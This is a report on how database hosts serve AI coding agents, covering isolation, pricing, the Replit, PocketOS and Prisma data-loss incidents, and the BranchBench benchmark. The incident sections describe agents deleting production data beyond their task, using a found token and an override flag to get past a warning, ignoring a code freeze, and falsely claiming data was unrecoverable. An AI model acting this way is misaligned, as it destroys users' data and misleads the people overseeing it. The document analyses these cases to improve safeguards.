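The tennis player never signed up with a database host. When an app builder uses Neon, the agent requests a project through Neon's API and Neon returns a running Postgres database, while the user stays inside the builder's product. The builder holds the Neon account and pays the bill.

This suits the user until the app becomes important. The club may then want to choose its own backups, or leave the builder without losing its bookings. Some builders therefore let the user claim the database, which moves it into the user's own account.

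Draftbit keeps the projects it manages in its own Supabase organisation, the account that groups its projects. When a user claims a project, it moves to an organisation that the user owns, along with its billing, team members and existing branches. Draftbit (2026) warns that the claim is irreversible.

Claiming the project also changes the agent's access. Before the claim, Draftbit's agent can build tables and change settings in the project. Afterwards, Draftbit's own panels for the project disappear, and the agent regains access only if the user connects it through Supabase's MCP server with their own account. The user can then decide how much access to give it, at about the time the data becomes worth protecting.

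Before users claim their projects, the weak spot is the builder's own credential. A full-access token for one organisation covers every project in it, and those projects may belong to thousands of unrelated people, so a mistake in the builder's software could affect far more people than a mistake by an agent working in one programmer's account.

### One database for each agent

In October 2025, Tiger Data released Agentic Postgres, an early example of a database service marketed for agents, built on the company's copy-on-write storage. At the time, its paying customers still waited minutes to fork a database. A programmer can do other work during that wait, but for an agent that writes the code in two minutes, the fork is by far the slowest part of the job.

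Ghost followed in June 2026. Tiger Data (2026) presents it as a database service for agents, which reach it through a command-line program or an MCP server. It offers fast forks, and its databases range from ephemeral to dedicated and always on. The company argues that isolated databases used to cost so much that teams reused a few shared environments, where one agent's mistake could disrupt everyone else. If each task, agent or hypothesis has its own database, a failure should damage only that database.

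That is true for queries, because a DROP TABLE in one database can't touch another. It is less certain for the control plane, where an agent needs a login that lets it create and fork databases. If the same login can delete any database in the account, the damage can spread well beyond one database, so separate databases limit the damage only when their credentials are separate too.

SurrealDB, which makes its own database program, deals with this more directly in Earth, a hosted service launched in November 2026. Hitchcock (2026) explains in *One isolated database per agent or customer* that giving each customer a separate database removes the need to filter every query by customer. Usually, all customers share one database, and every query carries a filter such as "only rows for customer 17". If a programmer or an agent forgets the filter once, the query returns other people's data.

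Hitchcock points out that a user defined on one database can't sign in to another, so a leaked credential exposes at most one customer. Earth adds a stronger boundary around each "instance", a deployment with its own storage and log. Each instance signs its tokens with its own key, so all other instances reject them. A full-access Supabase token isn't restricted in this way.

Separate databases make some work harder. A company that gives each of its thousand customers a separate database has to run a thousand queries to total the month's sales, and it must apply every change to the table structure a thousand times. Hitchcock counts each agent's ability to add its own tables as an advantage. It is useful for an agent's working notes, but in an ordinary business application it makes the databases' table structures gradually diverge.

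Supabase runs each project on its own compute instance, which is more than an agent needs to store forty rows. In October 2026 Supabase agreed to buy Turso, a company that rewrote SQLite. SQLite is a database program that is small enough to run inside a phone app and keeps a whole database in one file. Copplestone (2026), in *Supabase is acquiring Turso*, wants agents to create a database as easily as a file, and with as little thought about the cost. One Turso server can manage millions of databases, loading each when needed and suspending it afterwards. Deutscher (2026), in *Database startup Supabase raises $150M, acquires Turso*, expects agents to use these databases for simple tasks that don't need a full relational database.

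Apps that outgrow SQLite are supposed to move to Postgres. Firerun's *Supabase Buys Turso to Give AI Agents Their Own Databases* (2026) argues that this move is unlikely to be routine, because the two databases differ in their data types, SQL dialects and handling of simultaneous users. The move also affects safety. SQLite has no equivalent of Postgres roles or RLS policies, so a prototype that grows into a business needs its access rules written from scratch when it moves. UpGuard's findings suggest that people skip writing these rules even when they use Postgres from the start.

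Databricks is pursuing the same small workloads with a different approach. In August 2026 it bought Electric, whose version of Postgres runs inside an agent's own workspace and can synchronise data with Databricks' hosted service, according to Sacra.

### Why they are cheap enough to throw away

Most hosts used to charge for a running server whether or not it was in use, which made a separate database for each task too expensive. Suppose an app builder creates 10,000 databases in a month and its users work on each for ten minutes. If every database runs for 30 days, the builder pays for 7.2 million hours of compute. If each one shuts down after five idle minutes, it runs for fifteen minutes, and the total is 2,500 hours. The first total is nearly 3,000 times the second, so the price per hour has little effect on the comparison.

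Suspension saves so much only if the database starts quickly, because customers facing a two-minute restart would leave their databases running. According to Hitchcock, Earth creates an instance in about half a second and wakes an idle one in about 300 milliseconds. Giménez wants Supabase to reach a "quick millisecond-level operation".

A new database uses almost no storage, and a copy needs space only for the data that has changed. At 10 MB each, the 10,000 databases take up 100 GB. Neon's customers pay for a database only while it is in use or has data in it. According to Sacra, the minimum bill was $5 a month when Neon moved to charging by usage in August 2024.

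Ghost charges by the query, and its free plan includes 100 hours of compute a month and 1 TB of storage. The 100 hours are enough to run 400 databases for fifteen minutes each, which is consistent with the company's promise of hundreds of databases and forks. A dedicated database that never shuts down starts at $10 a month, so fifty would cost at least $500 a month.

Charging by usage brings a risk that a fixed monthly price didn't have. An agent stuck in a loop can run up charges all night, and it may not notice the mistake as a programmer creating databases by hand would. Many services send an email when spending passes a threshold, but this helps only if someone reads it in time. Ghost's paid plans instead have hard spending caps, which the infrastructure enforces whatever the agent intends, even when nobody is watching. Neon says its API lets app builders set similar limits through quotas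 for each of their users.

Hard spending caps can also cause harm. If a live shop shares a budget with agents' experiments, a runaway test can use up the budget and the shop may stop taking orders. Giving the experiments their own budget, just as they have their own databases, prevents this.

### Growth and containment

The hosts built several of these features to win customers. Users who don't need an account give up less often, and a free plan with room for hundreds of databases brings in agents that may later recommend the host. Neither feature limits what an agent can do, and both can add to the problem, since somebody must secure and eventually delete every new database. Kris Talajic, Supabase's head of sales for the Americas, told Knight's interviewers that security chiefs at large companies want control over apps that employees in sales or human resources now build without their IT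 departments.

Hard spending caps and separate signing keys are almost entirely containment measures. They win few customers by themselves, though a company that has had a surprise bill may look for a spending cap first.

Ghodsi and colleagues present Neon's low cost and instant copies mainly as reasons why agents suit the product, but the low cost also removes the best excuse for letting ten agents share one staging database. Teams that would never have paid for isolation now get it by default. Hosts would probably have built this for the revenue alone, but it may turn out to be the largest safety benefit of redesigning databases for agents.

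Suspending idle databases makes isolation affordable but provides little containment. A suspended database can't run queries, but on Neon a valid connection from anyone wakes it within a second. A forgotten prototype containing real names is therefore as exposed while suspended as it was when it was built.

The isolation also applies only to work that an agent can do on an empty database or a copy. If a shop asks an agent to correct a customer's order, the agent needs access to the production database, and having hundreds of other cheap databases doesn't limit what it can do there.

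## Deleted production databases and what the hosts changed, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 an agent deleted the database behind an app on Replit. In April 2026 another agent deleted the production database that PocketOS, a small software company, hosted on Railway. Both owners got their data back, and both hosts changed their products within days. In July 2026 a wrong setting in a migration tool emptied a third database, and most of the hosts' changes wouldn't have prevented that.

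### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, which holds events and hosts an online community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for its members with Replit's agent. He loved it at first, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he wasn't angry about running up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 subscription in three and a half days. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database.

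His company's account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent that a code freeze was in effect, meaning nobody could change the program. Replit offered no other way to declare one. The project's notes file also contained instructions to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent's admission that it broke these rules, and traces the loss to a database push command, which alters a database's tables to match the program's code.

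Lemkin has said he told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do it. SaaStr treats these as warnings about the freeze, but The Register quotes the remark from a video in which he also complained about a 4,000-record database of invented people.

It is even less clear why the agent ran the command. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" after its queries came back empty. That is the agent's own word, and it is weak evidence because a model writes its explanation after it acts. Hackaday quotes a message in which the agent reported finding the database already empty, so even the order of events is uncertain. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

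A simpler cause, which Replit could fix, was that each app used the same database for development and for its live version. Replit said this in the opening line of its later announcement, which PulseAugur indexes. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined such an arrangement. The agent could reach live data through its ordinary connection, without special access.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database because the agent had destroyed every version. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback, apparently relying on the agent's claim. Replit already saved checkpoints of each app, and according to Neon, which supplied the databases, a checkpoint became a branch containing the data at that moment. Neon typically kept this history for up to seven days, so if Lemkin had believed the agent for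 a week, the data might have been lost for good.

### How Replit separated development from production

Replit ran the agent, the database and the hosting, so it could make changes without waiting for another company. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, describes an app that Lemkin built entirely within Replit. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said that his staff had worked over the weekend to start separating development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation was in beta.

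Every published app now has separate development and production databases, according to Replit's *Development and production*. The program finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL. This setting contains the development database's address in the workspace, where the agent runs, and the production database's address in the published app. The agent can read production data only through a read replica, so it can't change that data. An agent that ignores a code freeze today can still damage the development database, but the same push command would not change the live records.

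The agent can still change production in one way, because an app's tables have to change as the app does. When the user publishes, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the production database, so a column dropped in development is also dropped in production. Replit first flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. The publishing tool treats a renamed column as one column removed and another added, so it deletes the old column's data unless the user confirms the rename. Replit sells to people who can't program, and some of them will find it hard to say whether a column was renamed.

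The restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages. A user can add the address of an outside database, such as one at Supabase, to the app's stored secrets, where the agent can look for it. Replit does not make that database read-only.

Separating the databases also changed how recovery works. A checkpoint rollback now restores the code, the agent's memory and the development database, but never touches production. For production, Replit's *Data recovery* describes point-in-time recovery, which is on by default and can restore the database to any second in the past seven days. Customers on some plans can extend this to 28 days or add daily backups, and anyone can turn it off. Restoring replaces the live data, and the user can then go further back but not forward again, so a user who mistypes the time can lose a day of orders. If a user deletes the production database,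 Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days.

Replit gave the agent access to its documentation, to give it information about rollbacks, and added a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr correctly objects that these changes still don't enforce a code freeze, but a freeze matters less for the data once the agent can't write to production.

Older apps took longer to fix. Under the earlier system, a user who copied an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy wrote to the same database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's post.

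### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account of how the company lost its production data. Crane was using the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, and the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data at Railway, which hosts applications and their databases.

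The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning a login it needed didn't match what the system expected. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where a service on Railway keeps its data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed an API token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses with Railway's command-line program. He didn't know that it also worked for everything else in the API. The agent sent one request, volumeDelete, with the token and a volume's identifier. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

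When he asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about such details because they come from the chatbot. The request itself is better evidence. It contains a long identifier and doesn't mention an environment, so neither the agent nor a person watching could have told from the command which data would be deleted.

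Wiping the volume also deleted all its backups. Railway's documentation warned of this, but Crane learned this only afterwards. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe's payment records. Stripe was still billing customers who had joined in the previous three months, although their accounts no longer existed.

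The agent deleted the database on Friday, 24 April 2026. In Crane's post, which LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* reproduces with the date 25 April, he writes that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", calls the current day Saturday, and describes 23 April as the day before the incident. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to Friday, 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday.

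Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway did recover it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's post of 27 April saying that the company's chief executive had just told him.

### Railway's delayed deletion

Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume on the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that did so through this API call had no grace period. A Railway user, sungkhum, asked about this on the company's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* and was told that the dashboard's grace period had existed for some time but the API call took an older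 path without it.

Railway has now added the same soft delete to its API. Railway marks the volume as deleted and schedules its destruction for 48 hours later. Until then, the customer can undo the deletion and Railway pays for the storage. Deletion requests still succeed, so customers don't have to rewrite scripts that clean up after automated tests.

Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. That would have prevented the deletion, whereas a soft delete only makes it reversible. But a confirmation would also stop every legitimate script that runs at night, and the host can't exempt those scripts because a token doesn't show who is using it. A soft delete works without that information, so it is the better choice for data that a customer can do without for an hour. A rental company on a Saturday morning would still have an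 outage, even if somebody reversed the deletion after an hour.

The delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed almost at once. But if an agent deletes a little-used database at five on a Friday afternoon and the staff come back at nine on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the data is gone. Replit's seven days would cover that weekend. Abdelwahab does not say in the post whether a token that can delete a volume can also cut the waiting period short. This matters because an agent trying to finish a clean-up might do so.

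Soft delete applies only when the volume itself is deleted. If an agent connects to Postgres and drops every table, the volume stays in place, so the 48-hour period doesn't begin and the tables can only be restored from a backup.

### Keeping backups away from the data they protect

A backup on the same disk as the database lets a programmer undo a bad change to a table, but it is lost if the disk is lost. A copy on another disk survives that, but the host may still delete it along with the database. PocketOS lost its backups this way, whatever hardware they were on, when one request deleted both them and the database.

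Crane and Abdelwahab describe the backups differently. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and that a copy kept there isn't a backup. Abdelwahab writes that the old API path performed a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that belong to it, and that this made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. His wording implies that they still existed somewhere. Railway responded by also delaying the deletion of backups, but didn't announce that it would store them elsewhere.

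Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups of its customers' data at another site in case of fires and hardware failures, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify whether PocketOS's data came from these copies, but a customer's token apparently can't delete them, as it could Crane's own backups. Customers can't restore them either. Crane spent a weekend relying on a three-month-old copy while Railway's engineers worked out what they could recover.

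A business that can't wait that long needs another copy it can restore without the host's help, under a login its agents don't have. If the business sends a nightly copy to a second provider but keeps that provider's password in the same project folder, an agent that searches the folder for credentials can delete both the database and the copy.

### The token that could do too much

Abdelwahab's list of token types shows that Railway customers could already get a token for one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment. Crane's claim that every Railway token works like an administrator's password is therefore too broad. PocketOS's token was the widest type, with access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab admits that the page for creating tokens steered people towards this type, and Railway promised to make the choice clearer.

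Abdelwahab also makes the questionable claim that the right scope existed. The narrower tokens in his list limit where they can be used, and only OAuth, which outside applications use, has detailed permissions for kinds of action. If the services whose web addresses Crane wanted to change were live, the narrowest ordinary token for the job would have covered the production environment. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that this token would have prevented the deletion of a volume there. Crane was therefore right to demand tokens limited by operation, even though he overstated the fault.

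Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, the credentials expire quickly, and no token remains on disk. He concludes that an agent can't go rogue through the server because its tools are fixed. As at Supabase, that holds only for an agent without a command line. PocketOS's agent had one and would have found the old token just as easily with the MCP server installed.

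Such forgotten tokens can stay valid for years. On 21 October 2026, Railway invalidated every user session and token, including forgotten ones, after an outside attack (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*).

### Where the PocketOS deletion could have stopped

| Step | Control that would have stopped or reversed it | Position after Railway's changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch in staging and decides to delete a volume | The harness holds destructive commands until a person approves them | Cursor already advertised such a check |
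| It searches unrelated files and finds a token | A sandbox that hides those files, or a login that leaves no token on the disk | Railway's MCP server needs no stored token, but customers can still store one |
| The token, made for web addresses, works for the whole account | A token valid only for changes to web addresses | Railway promises a clearer choice of token |
| The agent requests the deletion without checking what the volume holds | A confirmation that only a person can complete | Railway chose a delay instead |
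| Railway deletes the volume at once | Soft delete | The API now waits 48 hours |
| The backups disappear with the volume | Backups that the same request can't remove | Railway delays their deletion and keeps separate disaster backups |
| Railway can't say for over 30 hours whether it can recover the data | A rehearsed restore with a published time limit | Railway has announced no time limit |

Any one of the first four controls could have prevented the loss if it had worked. The first is the least certain to work. Crane had written safety rules into his project and was paying for the model he considered the best on the market, but the agent still deleted the data. The harness had to recognise that an ordinary web request with the word volumeDelete in the middle was destructive. Soft delete, in the fifth row, didn't depend on the agent's software recognising this, and it would have let Crane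 undo the deletion on Friday afternoon.

### Whom they blamed

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and considered Railway's faults arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data there. He said Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands but didn't deliver it. He cited an earlier case from December 2025 in which a Cursor staff member acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning. He put off the question of how far Anthropic's model was responsible. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

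Crane's evidence against Cursor is weaker than it looks. He relies on the agent's confession that it had violated every principle it was given. But the rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, which act on the project's code, and a request to a hosting company isn't a git command. A careful person would see that the rule's purpose covers both, and Crane could reasonably expect the same of the model. The episode still supports his broader point that a written instruction can't be the only safeguard, because nobody can list every dangerous command in advance.

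Railway accepted part of the blame. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab faulted the old API path and the design of the token page. He also faulted agents in general. He said they act on an interpretation of a task that can drift, and have little sense of how much damage a command can do. He may be right about agents, but a script written by a programmer could have deleted the same data by sending the same request.

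Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that some social media users blamed PocketOS for giving its agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to let an agent near production. Crane didn't knowingly make that decision, but an agent on a programmer's machine can normally open any file the programmer can, so leaving a powerful token in one of them amounts to giving the agent access. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and Railway concedes that its page didn't make this clear.

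The Stack made a similar argument against Lemkin, suggesting that he hadn't read the manual, since Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback he believed impossible. It also questioned whether a nine-day-old experiment counted as "production". Both points are fair, though Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" to people who were unlikely to study how its databases worked.

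### The Supabase database that Prisma's tool emptied

In late July 2026, a developer was ten minutes into a session with an agent when every table in a production database hosted on Supabase was found empty. Will Madden (2026) describes the incident in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Madden leads the team behind Prisma's open-source library, which programs use to work with databases and which also writes and runs migrations.

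To plan a migration, older versions of the library had to work out what tables the existing migrations produce. They did this by emptying a second database, called the shadow database, and replaying every migration in it. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosts don't allow that, so the developer has to enter an address in a setting called shadowDatabaseUrl. If somebody enters the production address there, the tool empties the production database without a confirmation prompt, because emptying the shadow database is a normal part of planning.

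Madden doesn't name the developer or say who entered the wrong address or whether the data was recovered. He is also promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database. The mechanism is still plausible, because Prisma's documentation warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data.

Railway's soft delete would not have helped, because nobody deleted the whole database. Neither would a token limited to certain projects or actions, because the tool connected with the database password, which bypasses such limits at Supabase. A confirmation would have helped only if the tool had identified the step as dangerous. When Prisma detects an agent, versions since 6.15 refuse to run its most destructive commands until a person consents, but planning a migration looks harmless.

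Separating development from production, as Replit does, would have prevented this loss. If the agent's workspace had held only the address of a development database, a mistake in that setting could at worst have emptied the development database. The cheap, short-lived databases that hosts now offer are also an obvious choice for the shadow database. If the tool could request a new one for each run, nobody would have to enter an address and risk getting it wrong. If prevention failed, a separate backup would still limit the loss, though restoring one of Supabase's daily backups could still lose up to a day of customers' data.

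A database role that can't drop or empty tables would also have prevented the damage, but many migrations can't run under such a role. Developers therefore tend to give migration tools the owner's password, so a mistake in the settings can do as much damage as the owner could.

Madden argues that these are failures of tools, not agents. In another of his examples, an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables because the settings file pointed to production. A warning stopped the command, but the tool's error message named the option that would override the warning, and the agent used that option. Push commands carry a similar risk because they can delete any data that no longer fits the code. He also mentions an agent that deleted a database at Amazon along with its snapshots, the same backup problem that PocketOS had at a much smaller host.

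Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the tables, without connecting to a database. Each database has a marker that records which version of the description it matches. A migration specifies its starting version and runs only on a database marked with that version, so one that a programmer planned for a development database will usually stop if it reaches a production database in a different state. If both databases are at the same version, this check won't stop the migration. When an update would destroy data, the tool lists the affected tables and columns, and consent applies only to those.

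An agent that has the password can ignore all of this and connect directly, as Madden acknowledges. Prisma plans to prevent this for databases it hosts with a service that runs migrations remotely. The agent would have a token to request a migration, but no database password. The service could test the migration on a copy of production, then back up the database before running it. An agent could still request a migration that drops the wrong table, but there would be a backup from just before it ran.

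## Tests of database branching under agents' workloads, 2025 and 2026

Branches protect production databases from agents only if hosts can supply them quickly and cheaply enough to keep up with agents' use. In August 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that existing databases fell far short of this. A group at Columbia University tested several of these databases in 2026.

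### Twenty times more branches

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks. It cites only Neon's website for these figures. DoltHub's *Agents Need Branches* (2025) says their origin is unclear but agrees that agents branch and roll back more than people. Two of the paper's fifteen authors, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, co-founded Databricks, which had agreed to buy Neon that May, so the figures may come from inside the company.

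The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are totals or averages. If they are totals, and agents had created about four in five of Neon's databases, an agent's database had about five times as many branches as a person's. If they are averages per database, it had 20 times as many. Either way, agents rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch, which is consistent with agents trying changes, checking them and often discarding them.

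Liu and colleagues call this habit agentic speculation. In one of their experiments, models answered questions by writing SQL, and the success rate rose by between 14% and 70% as the models made more attempts. The models were small and are now old, and the task only involved reading data. The experiment supports the claim that agents gain from repeated attempts, but it didn't test branching.

Changing data is harder. An agent finding a new crew for a late flight, for example, could try dozens of assignments, each changing several tables, and show the best few to a person. A transaction can't keep such attempts side by side, so Liu and colleagues want "multi-world isolation", in which each attempt has its own version of the data, unaffected by the others' changes. The versions may share storage, because most of their contents are the same. An agent might create thousands of them and keep one.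 Some agents would also need to merge their versions with each other and with production, although most hosts can't even merge a branch into the database it came from.

### How BranchBench works

The Columbia group (Ang and colleagues) released the benchmark BranchBench in April 2026. It simulates agents without a language model, using worker threads that run prepared SQL on a fictional wholesaler's database, with tables for warehouses, stock, customers and orders.

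Each worker repeats four phases. It creates a branch from an existing one and connects to the new branch, changes the branch's tables or data (mutate), runs queries to judge the result (evaluate), and deletes the branch with a set probability (prune). The five workloads differ in how many workers they use, how deep the branches go and what happens in each phase.

| Workload | Workers × steps each | Maximum depth | Changes per step | Queries per step | Chance of deletion |
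|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 5 × 20 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Failure reproduction | 1 × 10 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 100% |
| Data cleaning | 10 × 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Tree search | 10 × 100 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Simulation | 1,000 × 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 100% |

In software development, agents add features that need new columns, such as the loyalty tiers in the earlier example. In failure reproduction, agents look for the past transaction that caused an error. If the log has 1,000 transactions, the agent replays the first 500 on a branch and checks for the error to learn which half to search next. Ten branches are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves one transaction. In data cleaning, agents try different repairs for missing or suspicious values and compare the results.

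Tree search needs the largest number of long-lived branches. For example, an agent that assigns orders to warehouses creates a branch for each warehouse it considers for the first order, estimates the total shipping cost of each plan, and returns to the most promising branch to place the next order. It has to keep many half-finished plans because one that looks poor now may turn out best. Ang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this method, Monte Carlo tree search, raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%. A model that solves most tasks at the first attempt would have less to gain.

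### No system finished all five

Ang and colleagues tested Neon, Xata, Tiger Data and DoltgreSQL, the version of Dolt for Postgres users. They also tested copy-on-write clones and transactions in ordinary Postgres 18. Each system had two hours per workload. The table gives the number of completed steps where they report one.

| System | Software development (100 steps) | Failure reproduction (10) | Data cleaning (200) | Tree search (1,000) | Simulation (1,000) |
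|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 25 | Finished | 26 | 33 | 348 |
| Dolt | Finished | Finished | Finished | 170 | Unfinished, count unknown |
| Tiger Data | Partial | Finished | 16 | Partial | Failed |
| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Postgres clones | Failed | Finished | Failed | Failed | Finished |
| Postgres transactions | Failed | Finished | Failed | Failed | Finished |

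Neon failed because it took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. It registers each branch with its control plane and starts a separate Postgres server for it, while Dolt only changes a pointer. Dolt failed because it was slow to answer larger queries once a branch was running, taking 5 to 4,000 times as long as Neon to read ranges of rows and join tables.

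The separate servers also helped when many branches were busy at once. Neon's total reading speed rose almost in proportion to the number of branches, up to its limit of 20. Dolt's stopped rising at four branches because they all shared one machine's processors and disk.

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), by a larger group at the same laboratory, reports that Neon completed 3% of a 1,000-step search and Dolt 17%. These figures match the 33 and 170 steps in the table, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and don't confirm them independently. Neon stopped early because it had reached its limit on active branches. Dolt kept going but averaged one step every 42 seconds with ten workers running. At that pace, the whole search would have taken nearly twelve hours.

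The storage figures are less reliable, because Neon updates its own only once an hour, and Ang and colleagues trust them only as a rough guide. Even so, a branch appears to take up substantial space when an agent changes many rows. In software development, Neon used 4 GB of extra storage and Dolt 93 MB, although Neon completed only a quarter as many steps. Each step added a column and filled it in for every customer, so the branch could no longer share those customers' pages with its parent. In failure reproduction, Dolt used more space than Neon because it keeps the history of deleted branches.

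### A thousand simulated months

The simulation workload shows how much a result can depend on how a benchmark counts. Suppose the wholesaler wants to know how likely it is to run out of stock next month. A thousand workers start at once, and each creates a branch from the same starting state, makes 50 changes that represent a month of orders and deliveries, runs one query to add up shortages and costs, and deletes the branch. In all, the workers make 50,000 changes and run 1,000 queries, and the benchmark combines the thousand results to estimate the risk.

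Neon allowed only 20 active branches at a time, even on its most expensive plan. When it refused a branch, the benchmark recorded a failed step and moved on, and 348 of the 1,000 trials finished. Ang and colleagues count this as a complete failure because the final calculation needs every trial. That is rather strict, since an estimate from 348 trials would have a margin of error about 1.7 times as large as one from 1,000 if the trials were lost at random. If the workers had queued for branches, the trials would have needed 50 rounds of 20, with almost two and a half minutes for each round. Queueing would help much less in tree search, where the agent has to keep its branches.

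Dolt could create the branches quickly, but the queries took too long. DoltHub later timed this query at about 44 seconds on DoltgreSQL, so running it a thousand times in sequence would take more than 12 hours. The test machine's 16 processors could in theory have shared the work and finished in 46 minutes, but a thousand workers competing for the same memory and disk would take much longer.

Ordinary Postgres finished the simulation using transactions. Each worker opened one, made its changes, ran the query and rolled everything back. No trial's changes had to be kept after its step, so the simulation didn't need a branching database, even though it was one of the two workloads with the most branches. Software development needed one despite having a tenth as many branches.

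### DoltHub's reply

The first version of the BranchBench paper attributes Dolt's slow reads to branches and changes accumulating in its tree. But in one of the paper's smaller tests, where a single thread read from a single branch, neither Dolt nor Neon slowed down as the researchers added branches. This casts doubt on branches as a cause. In a shorter version from May, Ang and colleagues present the range of 5 to 4,000 times as a comparison with Neon's speed.

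DoltHub (2026) welcomed the BranchBench benchmark in early June but said there was "no good excuse" for a query that took 4,000 times as long on Dolt as on Neon. It said most of Dolt's slower queries took two to five times as long. Three weeks later, DoltHub explained two of the worst cases in its *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026).

The first was a query for about a hundred consecutive orders, identified by warehouse, district and order number together. Postgres found them through an index in about 1.5 milliseconds. DoltgreSQL failed to use its index for this kind of comparison and checked all 150,000 orders, which took about a second, or 688 times as long. After a fix, its time was within about 5% of Postgres's.

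The other was the simulation query, which joins order lines to stock records. DoltgreSQL looked up the stock for each order line separately, while Postgres built a table of the stock records in memory and matched the order lines against it. After several fixes, DoltgreSQL took about 18 times as long as Postgres, down from 206 times. The query now takes four seconds, so a thousand of them would take a little over an hour even if run one at a time. DoltHub suspects that most of the remaining gap comes from how Dolt reads data from disk, and notes that Postgres splits the work among several processes.

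Much of the slowness therefore had little to do with branching, since ignoring an index slows queries just as much on a database without branches. But a factor of 18 is still large for an agent that has to score hundreds of plans. DoltHub also timed individual queries, not the full benchmark.

DoltHub also objected to how BranchBench compares branches, which is to query each one over a separate connection and combine the answers itself. DoltHub says that Dolt can query several branches in one SQL statement, which contradicts Ang and colleagues' finding that no system can. An agent using this feature could compare its attempts with less work than BranchBench's method requires.

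### Hosted Neon against self-hosted Dolt

The researchers ran Dolt on a machine they had rented and configured. They couldn't get Neon's open-source version to run reliably that way, so they used Neon's hosted service in the same Amazon region. The May version of the paper acknowledges that this isn't a controlled comparison. Neon's times include trips across the network and through its control plane. Dolt was faster than Neon at fetching single rows because the network delay was longer than the query itself.

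Much of the 1,500-fold difference in switching time is probably due to Neon having to connect to a separate remote server, while the other system only changes a pointer on a server already in use. Neon's customers would still experience the delay, so the figure is useful for choosing a service, but it is much weaker evidence about which storage design is better.

The results for Xata and Tiger Data support only limited conclusions. Xata's staff disabled the researchers' access during the experiments, and undocumented rate limits in Tiger Data's API caused several runs to fail. A host has good reason to restrict an account that suddenly requests hundreds of databases, since a runaway agent would behave in much the same way. Ang and colleagues also found, however, that both hosts took far longer than the others to create a branch.

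The published settings also appear inconsistent. The data-cleaning workload allows ten branches from the starting database, three from each of those, and three from each of those in turn, for a maximum of 130. But its workers are supposed to create 200 branches and delete none. The benchmark's code may apply the limits differently than the paper describes.

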